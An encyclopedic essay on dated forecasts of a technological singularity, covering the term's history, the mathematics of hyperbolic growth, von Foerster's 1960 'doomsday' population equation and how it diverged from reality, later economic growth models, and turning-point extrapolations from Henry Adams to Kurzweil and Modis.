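# Forecasts of the date of a technological singularity: their evidence and how they turned out

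## What the forecasts predicted and how a date can be scored

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which people can no longer foresee or control technological change, usually because of greater-than-human intelligence. Scientists, historians and futurists have predicted dates for it, or for something close to it, since before the First World War. The American historian Henry Adams arrived at 1921. Later forecasters picked years from the 1980s to the end of the twenty-first century, and in 2026 several heads of technology companies said the singularity had already begun.

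The dates differ partly because forecasters relied on different evidence. Some extended a growth curve, some compared computers with brains, and some guessed. The dates also differ because forecasters were predicting different events. Two people can both write "the singularity, around 2045" and mean events that might happen decades apart, or events of which only one ever happens.

### How the word came into use

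The earliest known use of "singularity" for technology is in *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. Von Neumann, a founder of game theory and a pioneer of electronic computing, had died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The remark is one sentence long and mentions no date or thinking machine. Ulam was paraphrasing, so it isn't certain which of the two men chose the word. He also judged that most of von Neumann's guesses about the events leading to the Second World War were right. After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but it did not come.

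Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, gave the word its present sense. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes his recollection that he first said "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In *Omni* magazine in January 1983, he compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole. Vinge thought von Neumann's notion was close to his own, except that von Neumann had in mind ordinary progress becoming too advanced to follow, while he meant what happens after technology produces something smarter than people. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) called superhumanity the essence of the event and said that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches.

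The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the term "singularity" to a much larger audience with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, in which he set the date at 2045.

### Four events under one name

By then the word "singularity" had taken on meanings well beyond Vinge's. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature and noted that many writers, including Vinge, mix them. Most forecasters who gave dates had one or more of four events in mind.

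One predicted event is the arrival of a machine smarter than any human. This is usually called superhuman intelligence, which means far surpassing the best human minds at practically all intellectual work. Most forecasters expect human-level AI, a machine that can do about everything a human mind can do, some time earlier. The British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion" of machines designing better machines, was writing about a machine. Vinge allowed four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, people joined very closely to computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. A first superhuman mind produced by geneticists would therefore fulfill Vinge's forecast but not Good's.

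Another event is the end of predictability, a time past which nobody can say anything useful about the future. The argument for it is that only a superhuman mind could forecast what another would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), illustrated this with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves a person could predict only by playing at its level. The philosopher Max More gave one reason this event is hard to date in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil 2002). A prediction horizon might be fixed at a particular year, or it might move ahead as people advance, the way a visible horizon does. People would never reach a moving horizon, so no date for it can be right or wrong.

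A merger of people with machines is a third possibility, and Kurzweil's forecast shows how easily a forecaster can shift between it and the others. In material accompanying the 2005 book, Kurzweil described an intimate merger of humanity with its technology as "just the precursor" to the singularity, which would come when technical progress became too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he described people merging with AI through layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, multiplying the computing power of their brains millions of times, and said that this was what he meant by the singularity. Both books give a date of around 2045, but the events are not quite the same, since machines could advance that quickly by 2045 without anyone having had their brain extended.

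Lastly, the predicted event can be mathematical, with a growth formula going to infinity in a particular year. Such a date can look exact to the day, but Sandberg, who lists "infinite progress" among his nine meanings of "singularity", comments that few, if any, find it plausible. He cites the more sensible reading that a formula heading for infinity points to a change of regime, in which something the formula leaves out must take over before the date.

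Yudkowsky objected to mixing these ideas because their strong versions conflict, even though their modest versions support one another. Suppose someone extrapolates Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to 2099. If machines pass human intelligence before then, the intelligence-explosion view implies that they will speed everything up and the extrapolation will be far too low. The unpredictability view implies that no forecast for 2099 is possible. Kurzweil's forecasts of human-level AI by the end of the 2020s and the singularity in 2045 show a similar tension. Anyone who expects rapid, runaway progress once machines can improve themselves would find that gap of more than fifteen years surprisingly long.

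### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Whether a growth curve contains a date at all depends on one number. Take the equation

dN/dt = aN^(1+k)

where N is whatever is growing (population, say, or computing power), dN/dt is the speed at which it grows, and a is a positive constant. The number k measures how much extra push the quantity gives to its own growth as it becomes larger. Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes the equation in this form for the world-population model that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published in 1960, in which k came out at about 1.

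If k = 0, growth is proportional to size. The solution is

N(t) = N₀e^(at)

with N₀ the starting amount. This is exponential growth. The doubling time is about 0.69/a however large N has become, and every future year, near or distant, has a finite value. The curve never reaches infinity.

If k is above 0, divide both sides by N^(1+k) and integrate from the starting point. That gives

N₀^(−k) − N^(−k) = kat

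and therefore

N(t) = N₀ / (1 − kaN₀^k t)^(1/k)

The bracket shrinks over time and reaches zero at t* = 1/(kaN₀^k), where the formula divides by zero and N becomes infinite, a pattern called hyperbolic growth.

If both curves start at N₀ = 1 with a = 0.02 per year, each initially grows at 2 percent a year. The exponential curve doubles about every 35 years. The hyperbolic curve with k = 1 doubles after 25 years, again after another 12.5, and again after another 6.25. Because these intervals keep halving, their sum approaches 50 years, when the curve reaches infinity. In year 49 the hyperbolic quantity is 50 and the exponential one is about 2.7. The date of infinity is also very sensitive to k. With the same initial growth rate, the curve reaches infinity after 100 years if k = 0.5 and after 500 years if k = 0.1.

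Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions (2026)*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example dA/dt = A log(A), where A is the capability of an AI system. Its doubling times shrink roughly in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and their sum grows without limit. So A eventually exceeds any exponential but is still finite at every date.

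The computer scientist Ed Felten argued in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially, and said he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that human population had once grown at 0.001 percent a year, later at 0.01, then 0.1, then 1. Christiano has the stronger argument about the history, but he also granted that growth rates cannot keep rising forever, so Felten's main conclusion stands. A hyperbola may fit past growth well, but it must stop fitting before the date at which it reaches infinity.

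A hyperbola supplies a date by itself, but an exponential curve has no special point. Kurzweil's curves stay finite. In the exchange with More, he said that computing power had been doubling every three years early in the twentieth century and every year by 2002, which is faster than exponential but gives no infinity, and he insists that "singularity" is a metaphor. He therefore had to choose a threshold, and his 2045 is the year in which he expected newly made machine intelligence to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, describes the date as largely an extrapolation from hardware combined with a guess about how much machine computation would disrupt society. That guess matters a good deal, because at Kurzweil's own rate of one doubling a year, lowering the threshold to a million times would move the date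 to about 2035.

### The forecasts and their dates

Most of the entries below appear in *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, which AI Impacts published in 2015 and updated until 2022. The list includes only forecasts that came with some substantial reasoning, and it leaves out arguments that AI is impossible. A table drawn from it therefore leans towards people who expected human-level AI to arrive.

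| Forecaster | Made | Date given | Event meant | Kind of evidence | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams, historian | 1909 | 1921, or about 2025 | Human thought reaches its limit | Phases of history, each shorter than the last | Passed |
| Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, University of Illinois | 1960 | 13 November 2026 | Population formula goes to infinity | Growth curve | Passed |
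| I. J. Good, mathematician | 1965 | By the end of the twentieth century | Machine smarter than any human | Judgement | Passed |
| Good again | 1970 | 1993, give or take a decade | Human-level AI | Electronics, neuron counts, understanding of language | Passed |
| Hans Moravec, roboticist | 1978 | 1988 | Machines that think as well as people, if software kept pace | Computer hardware | Passed |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Computer hardware | Open |
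| Dani Eder, engineer | 1993 | 2035 | Brain-scale computing and an infinite population formula, at the same date | Computer hardware and a growth curve | Open |
| Dan Clemmensen, futurist | Mid-1990s | 2006 | Superhuman intelligence | Judgement | Passed |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1996 | 2021 | Runaway improvement of machines by machines | Computer hardware and a self-improvement model | Passed |
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | 1997 | First third of the twenty-first century | Superhuman intelligence | Computer hardware and brain science | Open |
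| Max More | 2002 | 2020 to 2100, best guess mid-century | Rapid passage to a posthuman condition | Trends in several technologies, and judgement | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | 2045 | Progress too fast for unenhanced people to follow | Computer hardware | Open |
| Peter Voss, AI entrepreneur | 2007 | Before 2017, probably before 2012 | Human-level AI | Judgement | Passed |

Eight of the thirteen predicted dates have passed. This is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems, because the dates that have not yet arrived are necessarily the later ones.

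### What it takes to score a date

To score a forecast date, one first needs an event that an outsider could recognise. Vinge in 1993 wrote of "greater than human intelligence". His notes for a later talk, *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge 2010), describe creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension, which is a stricter test. A machine that surpassed every mathematician but not every novelist might meet the 1993 wording but would fail the later one. Some formulas go to infinity, such as the one that gives an infinite human population on 13 November 2026. Since that cannot literally happen, one can instead check how long the curve kept fitting and whether the pattern of growth changed before the date.

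A forecast should be scored together with its conditions. In 1978 Moravec predicted that computers equal to a brain would be cheaply available within ten years, but his forecast of intelligent machines depended on software keeping pace. If software lagged, the absence of those machines in 1988 counts against the impression he gave more than against what he said. The hardware prediction did not depend on software, so a lag in software would not excuse a miss there.

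The forecast window is the span between the earliest and latest dates at which the forecaster expected the event. Each end can be scored separately. Vinge's lower limit of 2005 held, as did More's of 2020, setting aside what happened afterwards. A wide window is easier to satisfy and deserves less credit. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of machine learning, estimated in 1985 that a general theory of intelligence would take one to fifty years, and that a machine near human ability in some technical professions would follow ten or fifteen years later. Together, these estimates give a window for the machine of about 1996 to 2050. He was candid about his uncertainty, but a window that wide would be hard to get wrong.

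If the forecaster gave a probability, the score also depends on that. A common method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Good wrote only that an ultraintelligent machine within the century was "more probable than not". If that means just over 50 percent, his missed forecast scores a little over 0.25. A forecast of 90 percent would have scored 0.81. Bostrom called superhuman intelligence in the first third of this century plausible, which is nearly impossible to score, and added in 2008 that he did not put the chance above one half. If it hasn't arrived by the start of 2034, he will have been wrong about very little. In 2009, Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave 2028 as an expected value, which is an average over many possible years rather than a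 deadline.

Finally, a single author can have one forecast whose date has passed and another whose date is still open. Vinge predicted in the abstract of his 1993 talk that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years", and in the body he wrote that the creation itself would occur in that time. The symposium met on 30 and 31 March 1993, so the forecast expired at the end of March 2023. No such intelligence existed then, so the forecast missed, even if the means to create it existed.

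A few lines later, Vinge mentioned a complaint by the writer Charles Platt that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. A forecast of "thirty years from now" never comes due if people keep repeating it, so Vinge named calendar years. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He stood by those years in 2010, though he now called the singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic" outcome, so the forecast would not count as a miss if civilisation collapsed first. As of December 2026, the window has four years left and can't yet be scored as a hit or a miss. Because he offered it explicitly to clarify the vaguer phrase, it is the better candidate for his considered forecast. If a superhuman intelligence appeared in 2028, the window would be right, but the thirty-year forecast would be five years too early.

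## Dates from the growth of population and the economy

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published a formula in which the number of people on Earth becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They based it on 24 estimates of world population. Later forecasters fitted similar curves to population, world output and stock prices, and most of their dates fall between 2030 and the 2050s. These forecasts assume that growth, which has sped up over a very long time, will keep speeding up, and they require no opinion about thinking machines.

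### Twenty-four estimates and a formula

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the simplest case, in which each person adds the same net number of people every year and the population grows exponentially. Biologists normally adjust this model for crowding, because animals compete for food and space, which slows growth as numbers rise until the population levels off at a ceiling. But the biologist Raymond Pearl and others predicted a series of maximum human populations, and the world passed every one of them (*Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*).

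The Illinois group turned the correction around. People can communicate, so they can form what game theorists call coalitions. In the extreme case all of humanity acts as a single player against nature, and adding people may make that player stronger. The authors therefore let the growth rate per person, a, rise with the number of people, N:

a = a₀N^(1/k)

Putting this into the growth equation and solving it gives

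N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t is the date, K is a constant and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. The authors named t₀ "doomsday". (Their k is the reciprocal of the k used earlier for hyperbolic growth, but it came out so close to 1 that the two hardly differ.)

They then searched the literature for population estimates from the time of Christ to 1958 and dropped any that seemed to be copies of others. They fitted the three constants by least squares, which means choosing the values that make the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible in total. The fit gave t₀ = 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, with k = 0.990 and K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, so that

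N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7 percent. Under this formula, the population doubles in roughly half the time remaining before doomsday. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, puts the implied doubling time at five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. For the day before doomsday, the formula gives about 60 trillion people, each with about two square metres of land.

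The authors tried to show that the date was reliable by working out how closely earlier rulers could have predicted it from the evidence of their own day. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. They estimated that their own prediction was accurate to about ten years, and pointed out that they were extrapolating only 4 percent beyond their last observation.

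That 4 percent is misleading because it measures calendar time, and in the last 4 percent of the period the curve has to climb from under three billion to infinity. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, point out that physicists have the same trouble with materials near a critical point: if all the data lie far from the singularity, a curve can fit them well and still have large errors in its constants. On the interactive page *End of the world in 2026?*, readers can move doomsday to about 2100, set k at 1.17 and still get a reasonably good fit.

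### How much of it was a joke

A hundredth of a year is nearly four days, so "2026.87" covers roughly 12 to 16 November. Von Foerster was born on 13 November, which falls on a Friday in 2026. Joel Cohen, a population biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the day was a joke. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* notes that the paper never says so. The year came from the data, but it is hard to read the choice of day as anything but a joke.

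Von Foerster did not expect an infinite population either. Time (1960) reported that he was using the equation to draw attention to a simpler claim, that any population growing at an accelerating rate is heading for trouble even if food technology keeps up. The paper's best-known line is that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death". Von Foerster and his coauthors proposed a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population that would keep births equal to deaths. In 1960 this would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family.

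Luis Rocha, a systems scientist who discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks scoring it as a prediction misunderstands it. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), he argues that the original paper aimed to show that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for a population that can regulate itself, and to urge people to act before the planet's limits curbed the population. This fits the original paper's subtitle, which makes an infinite population conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years.

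It fits less well with how the authors behaved afterwards. *Science* printed critical letters, including those in *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961). According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), mathematicians and demographers called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and the authors vigorously defended both the mathematics and the conclusions. In 1962 they published another reply, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". In demography, a projection is the result of stated assumptions, and a forecast is a projection whose assumptions the demographer expects to hold. The 1960 paper is mostly a projection, but its claim to predict doomsday "within approximately 10 years" reads like a forecast, and many readers took it as one. In 1963 a witness from the chemical industry cited the paper to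 a Canadian parliamentary committee as a reason for using pesticides.

### How the curve came apart

The table sets the formula's values beside United Nations estimates of the actual population, both rounded.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Actual compared with formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8 percent above |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 13 percent above |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 8 percent above |
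| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6 percent above |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 10 percent below |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 70 percent below |

For thirty years, the equation erred mainly by underestimating the population. The mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science* in 1975 whether doomsday was on target, and in 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby answered in the same journal that the world was "still ahead of schedule". Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists both articles. Javier Birchenall, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reviewed the episode in *Science* in October 2026. He found that conventional projections repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s and that the equation was consistently more accurate, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026).

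Yet growth had already peaked, in 1963, at about 2.3 percent by IBTimes UK's figure. The formula sets annual growth at 0.99 divided by the number of years left, or about 1.5 percent for 1963, so the population rose above the predicted total. By the mid-1970s, actual growth had fallen to about 1.9 percent, the rate the formula then required. Actual growth kept falling and the required rate kept rising, but the population was so far above the prediction that the predicted total took about another twenty years to catch up. Anyone who checked only the total in 1975 or 1987 would have thought the equation was doing well.

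This lag explains why people give different dates for the failure. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy around 1993, but according to Willms, the population was still ahead of the equation's prediction in 1994. Both were describing the total population. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues looked at the growth rate instead, using 206 population values from the past twelve thousand years. If a population is growing hyperbolically, the reciprocal of its growth rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. They found that a curve with its singularity in 2026 described about 290 years of growth very well, but that growth had followed a quite different, slowing pattern for the last six decades.

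The world population was about 8.3 billion on 13 November 2026, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). Taken literally, the 1960 forecast's margin of error allows a date as late as the middle of 2032. This makes no practical difference, because even a curve with that date would require around 30 billion people now.

Birchenall thought the mistake was to treat temporary demographic changes as timeless laws, and he did not think the mathematics was wrong. He is quoted in *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, a report in the Austrian newspaper Tiroler Tageszeitung. He wrote that an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated from the Neolithic would have expected today's population by the year 1000. This example is a useful counterweight to the story about Charlemagne because it shows that the choice of starting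 point matters too. He gave the same warning to people who project today's low birth rates forward until the planet is empty.

### More people, more ideas

The fit may not be luck, because there is quite a good reason for population growth to speed up. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. Von Foerster and his colleagues hinted at this in their discussion of coalitions, and the economist Michael Kremer worked it out in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

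Kremer's model needs two assumptions. Suppose output is

Y = Ap^α

where A is the level of technology, p is the population, and α is less than 1 because the amount of land is fixed. As long as people live near subsistence, any improvement in technology leads to more children surviving, until output per person is back where it started. The population's growth rate is then the growth rate of technology divided by (1 − α). Now suppose that every person has the same small chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use the invention. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to the population, gp. Combining the two gives

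population growth rate = gp / (1 − α)

So a population twice as large has twice the percentage growth rate, which is hyperbolic growth with k equal to 1. The Illinois group had already estimated almost exactly that value from their data, without this derivation.

Kremer compared the model with population estimates going back a million years and found that larger populations had grown faster for most of that time. His other test is more persuasive for readers who distrust prehistoric population figures. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If people are the source of ideas, the larger regions should have progressed further by the time Europeans reached the rest. Kremer found that Eurasia and Africa had progressed furthest, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order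 of size. The population of Flinders Island had died out. Although there are only five regions, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals, this evidence doesn't depend on fitting a curve.

More food stopped leading to more people because birth rates fell. As countries grew richer, parents chose to have fewer children, and the extra output went into higher incomes. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev told the Austrian news agency APA, as reported in the Tiroler Tageszeitung, that surveys find people almost everywhere want about two children, so humanity had in effect installed the peoplo-stat for itself. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, which is about the cut the paper had proposed.

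Ediev also said that the hyperbola could never have worked as a forecast, because there is a limit to how many children women can have. Most of the earlier acceleration came from falling child mortality, which can't fall much further once it is low. Kenya, one of the fastest-growing countries of the twentieth century, peaked at close to 4 percent a year, and the doomsday formula requires 4 percent for the whole world by 2002. By this rough calculation, the curve would have failed a couple of decades before its date even if nobody had ever wanted a smaller family.

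The writer Scott Alexander concluded from this that the singularity had been cancelled around 1960. For most of history the world economy took less and less time to double, on a trend that pointed to a singularity in the early twenty-first century, but around 1960 the doubling times stopped shrinking. Alexander explains the change with Kremer's loop, in which population drives invention and invention drives output. When population stopped growing hyperbolically, output did too. Machines made up for some of the missing workers' labor, but not for the ideas those people would have had.

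This explains convincingly why the acceleration could not last, but less convincingly why it stopped when it did. The children whom parents chose not to have in 1965 would not have been working as researchers until about 1990, and in the meantime the number of scientists employed by governments and firms grew much faster than the population. If world growth slowed anyway, there was probably another cause as well, such as new ideas becoming harder to find.

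### Later curves and later dates

In 1993, Dani Eder posted a forecast that the singularity would come in 2035, based on two projections. A hyperbola fitted to population goes to infinity in that year, and growing computer power reaches the scale of the human brain in the same year.

Population growth was already too slow to support the population half of Eder's forecast when Eder posted it, although the totals still fit. A simple curve of the same type, 235 billion divided by the number of years left until 2035, gives 1.0 billion people for 1800, 1.7 billion for 1900, 3.1 billion for 1960 and 5.6 billion for 1993, all close to the actual figures. But it requires growth of 2.4 percent a year in 1993, when the actual rate was about 1.5 percent, and it gives 29 billion people for late 2026.

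The computing half can still be defended, and may even have been too cautious. The American supercomputer Frontier passed 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022, more than many estimates of what a brain does. But it makes little sense to count the agreement between the two halves as extra support, because nothing in the curves for births and chips would make them meet in a particular year.

By 2001, anyone fitting a hyperbola to population had to explain why growth had slowed since about 1970. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*, the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette combined population with world output and stock-market indices and arrived at 2052, give or take ten years. They read the singularity as an abrupt change to a new regime, and the slowdown as the rounding-off one would expect as a real system nears such a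 change. This may be right, but it means that very little that happens before the forecast window of 2042 to 2062 could count against the date, because faster growth would fit the curve and slower growth could be taken as the start of the transition.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, used a model that does not require output to become infinite. His paper *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes world output over two million years as a series of exponentials, each much faster than the last. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, about every 909 years under farming, and doubles every 6.3 years under industry. The world as a whole has not reached the industrial pace because, in Hanson's model, it is still partly in the farming mode. Growth was about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and is about 140 times faster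 under industry than under farming. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every one to two weeks.

Hanson based the date on a different regularity, which is that output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode before the next one appeared. If that pattern holds, a new mode might arrive within the twenty-first century. Hanson regarded this as weak evidence, and it is, since it generalises from two transitions. His model fits the steady growth since 1960 better than the hyperbolas do, because it includes long periods of steady growth between jumps. But it doesn't include a cause for the jumps, so it supports less confidence in the date of the next one than in its size.

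In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, an economist then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, returned to the hyperbola and added random shocks. He fitted his equation to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In the equation, growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger, and the shocks push growth up or down. Because each shock changes the size of the economy, it also changes all later growth. Output therefore reaches infinity in a different year in each run of the model, and the median year is 2047.

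Roodman's spread of dates improves on von Foerster's margin of error because it allows for wars, plagues and luck. Von Foerster's plus or minus 5.5 years covers only uncertainty about the constants and assumes that history follows the curve exactly. But Roodman's dates still depend on the same equation being right at all times, and for half a century the world economy has grown by a few percent a year without speeding up. In the model, that can only be a run of bad luck, whereas Kremer's loop suggests that it has a cause. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the course of human history is unstable, not as a literal prediction, and he thought AI was the most plausible way for accelerating growth to return.

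In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko refits population growth using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He finds slow exponential growth at first, then a gradual acceleration, and a true hyperbola only from about 1700, which he attributes to fossil fuels. The hyperbola has its singularity in 2030. The data depart from it in the twenty-first century, and his extended formula replaces the singularity with a peak in population in the same year. According to IBTimes UK, the United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s, at about 10.3 billion. One of the two forecasts is therefore badly wrong, and population data should soon show which.

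An earlier forecast of this kind has already failed. *Footprints to singularity* forecast with 80 percent confidence that world population would be 7.0 to 7.5 billion in 2020 and would peak at no more than 7.6 billion by 2023. The population was about 7.9 billion in 2020 and has since passed 8 billion. This model, too, had been fitted to the long acceleration of past growth. Forecasts based on much the same history have therefore included an infinite population in 2026, an infinite population in 2035 and a collapse beginning by 2023. A good fit is evidence that growth sped up, and perhaps of why it did, but the date depends on what the forecaster assumes will happen after the last data point.

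### AI in place of people

The loop needs something that increases with wealth and produces ideas. For most of history that was people. Alexander, who credits Paul Christiano with much of the argument, suggested that AI could take over this role. A richer economy can buy more computers and run more AI researchers on them. Their discoveries make the economy richer still, and the cycle repeats. If research grows in proportion to spending, and spending in proportion to output, the growth rate again rises with the size of the economy. The biological limits also disappear, because a copy of an AI system doesn't take twenty years to grow up and factories can increase the supply of chips by far more than 4 percent a year.

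Whether this would bring back hyperbolic growth depends partly on how much of the work AI can do. In Kremer's model, the people who invented technology also grew the food and raised the next generation. If an AI can prove theorems in an afternoon but has to wait months for a laboratory, a power station or a regulator, it speeds up only one step of the loop, and the slower steps limit growth. It also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If each improvement in technology takes much more research than the one before, extra researchers may only keep growth steady.

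Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues expect AI to avoid a singularity much as population did, because every growing system runs into constraints. Constraints surely rule out literally infinite growth, but little follows about how far growth might go first. They also reason by analogy with population, without fitting any curve to AI. Birchenall made a similar point more carefully when he wrote that current rates of progress in AI may be real and have large consequences without putting the world on an inevitable course towards endlessly accelerating growth.

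Even if AI completely restored the loop, the old dates would not apply. The time left until infinity would be counted from the year the loop closed, and it would again depend heavily on k. An economy growing at 3 percent a year when AI closed the loop would have 33 years left if k were 1 and more than 300 if k were 0.1. The new k would depend on how AI research responds to money, which no one can infer from two thousand years of population estimates. World output has not yet begun to accelerate in this way, so there is also no growth record from which to estimate the new k.

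## Dates from lists of turning points in history

Other forecasters started from lists of major turning points in history, such as the origin of life, language, farming, printing and the computer. Population can be counted and economic output roughly estimated, but turning points can be counted only after someone chooses which events qualify. The forecasters measured the years between the events. These gaps become shorter towards the present, and if they keep shrinking in the same way, they reach zero at a particular date, which several authors have called a singularity.

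### How shrinking gaps produce a date

Take an invented list of five turning points, in the years 400, 1200, 1600, 1800 and 1900. The gaps are 800, 400, 200 and 100 years, each half as long as the one before. On the same pattern, the next turning points come in 1950, in 1975 and in the middle of 1987. As with the halving intervals of a hyperbola, the series never stops but has a finite sum:

800 + 400 + 200 + 100 + … = 800 / (1 − 1/2) = 1600

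Counting 1600 years from the year 400 gives the year 2000, by which time an infinite number of turning points would have happened.

More generally, if each gap is 1/α as long as the one before, the time left after the latest turning point is the latest gap divided by (α − 1). The predicted date therefore depends heavily on the last gap. If the compiler had put the fifth event in 1920 instead of 1900, the last gap would be 120 years and the same rule would give 2040 instead of 2000.

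Authors disagree about whether this pattern is exponential or hyperbolic, and both are right. The pace rises exponentially with the number of the turning point (first, second, third) and hyperbolically with the calendar date. The rise by date is hyperbolic because each gap in the example is half of the time then remaining, so the number of turning points per year is 2 divided by the years left.

### Henry Adams and the square root

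Henry Adams made the earliest calculation of this sort in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay dated 1 January 1909 that later appeared in his *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). He borrowed the idea of a phase from physical chemistry, which describes how ice turns abruptly into water and water into steam. He believed human thought changed direction just as abruptly, and he was most confident about the change from religious to mechanical thinking in the age of Galileo, Bacon and Descartes. He dated the resulting Mechanical Phase from 1600 to 1900.

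For the other phases he used a "law of squares" taken from electricity, under which each phase's length in years is the square root of the length of the one before. Going backwards, 300 squared gave a Religious Phase of 90,000 years. Going forwards, the square root of 300 gave an Electric Phase of about seventeen and a half years, ending in 1917. The square root of that gave an "Ethereal Phase" of about four years, which would bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the Mechanical Phase lasted another hundred years, the limit would come in about 2025.

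Adams's dates depend on his measuring time in years, because the square root of a length of time changes with the unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, so the Electric Phase would have ended in 1905, before Adams wrote. In centuries, the same phase would last until about 2073. Repeated square roots also approach 1, not zero, so the later phases would each last about a year and go on forever. The series ends in 1921 only because Adams named no phases after that.

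Adams died in 1918, before the first of his dates. Physicists worked out quantum mechanics a few years after 1921, which is hard to reconcile with thought having reached its limit, and 2025 also passed without any such limit. Adams had not insisted on 1921 (he commented, "It may well be!"), and he left it to physicists to find better values. His date of 2025 is close to several that later authors calculated, but he got it by adding a round hundred years to his main assumption.

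### Kurzweil's chart and Modis's two curves

Kurzweil opened his 2005 book with charts of turning points running from the early history of the Galaxy to modern technology. One chart combines fifteen lists. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis the years until the next event. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points lie close to a straight line.

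A blogger in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) extended a related chart that stopped about thirty years before the present. On the extended chart, major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart by September 2005. Kurzweil replied that nobody can validly extend such a chart, because its axis measures time back from the present and cannot show future dates. He used the charts only to show that change had sped up. That is a good answer, and it fits his practice, since he derived 2045 from computer hardware. But he has also described progress as doubling in fourteen years, then in seven, and so on. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, continued that sequence down to fractions of a day to show that it becomes absurd. The intervals add up to 28 years, so a series starting in 2000 would end in 2028.

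Kurzweil's data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist who runs a forecasting consultancy. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, had gathered 302 dates from thirteen lists and reduced them to 28 standard milestones. He defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the years until the next one. If all milestones are equally important, then

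complexity added = constant / years until the next milestone

So in this work "complexity" is the gap turned upside down. Nobody measured it separately.

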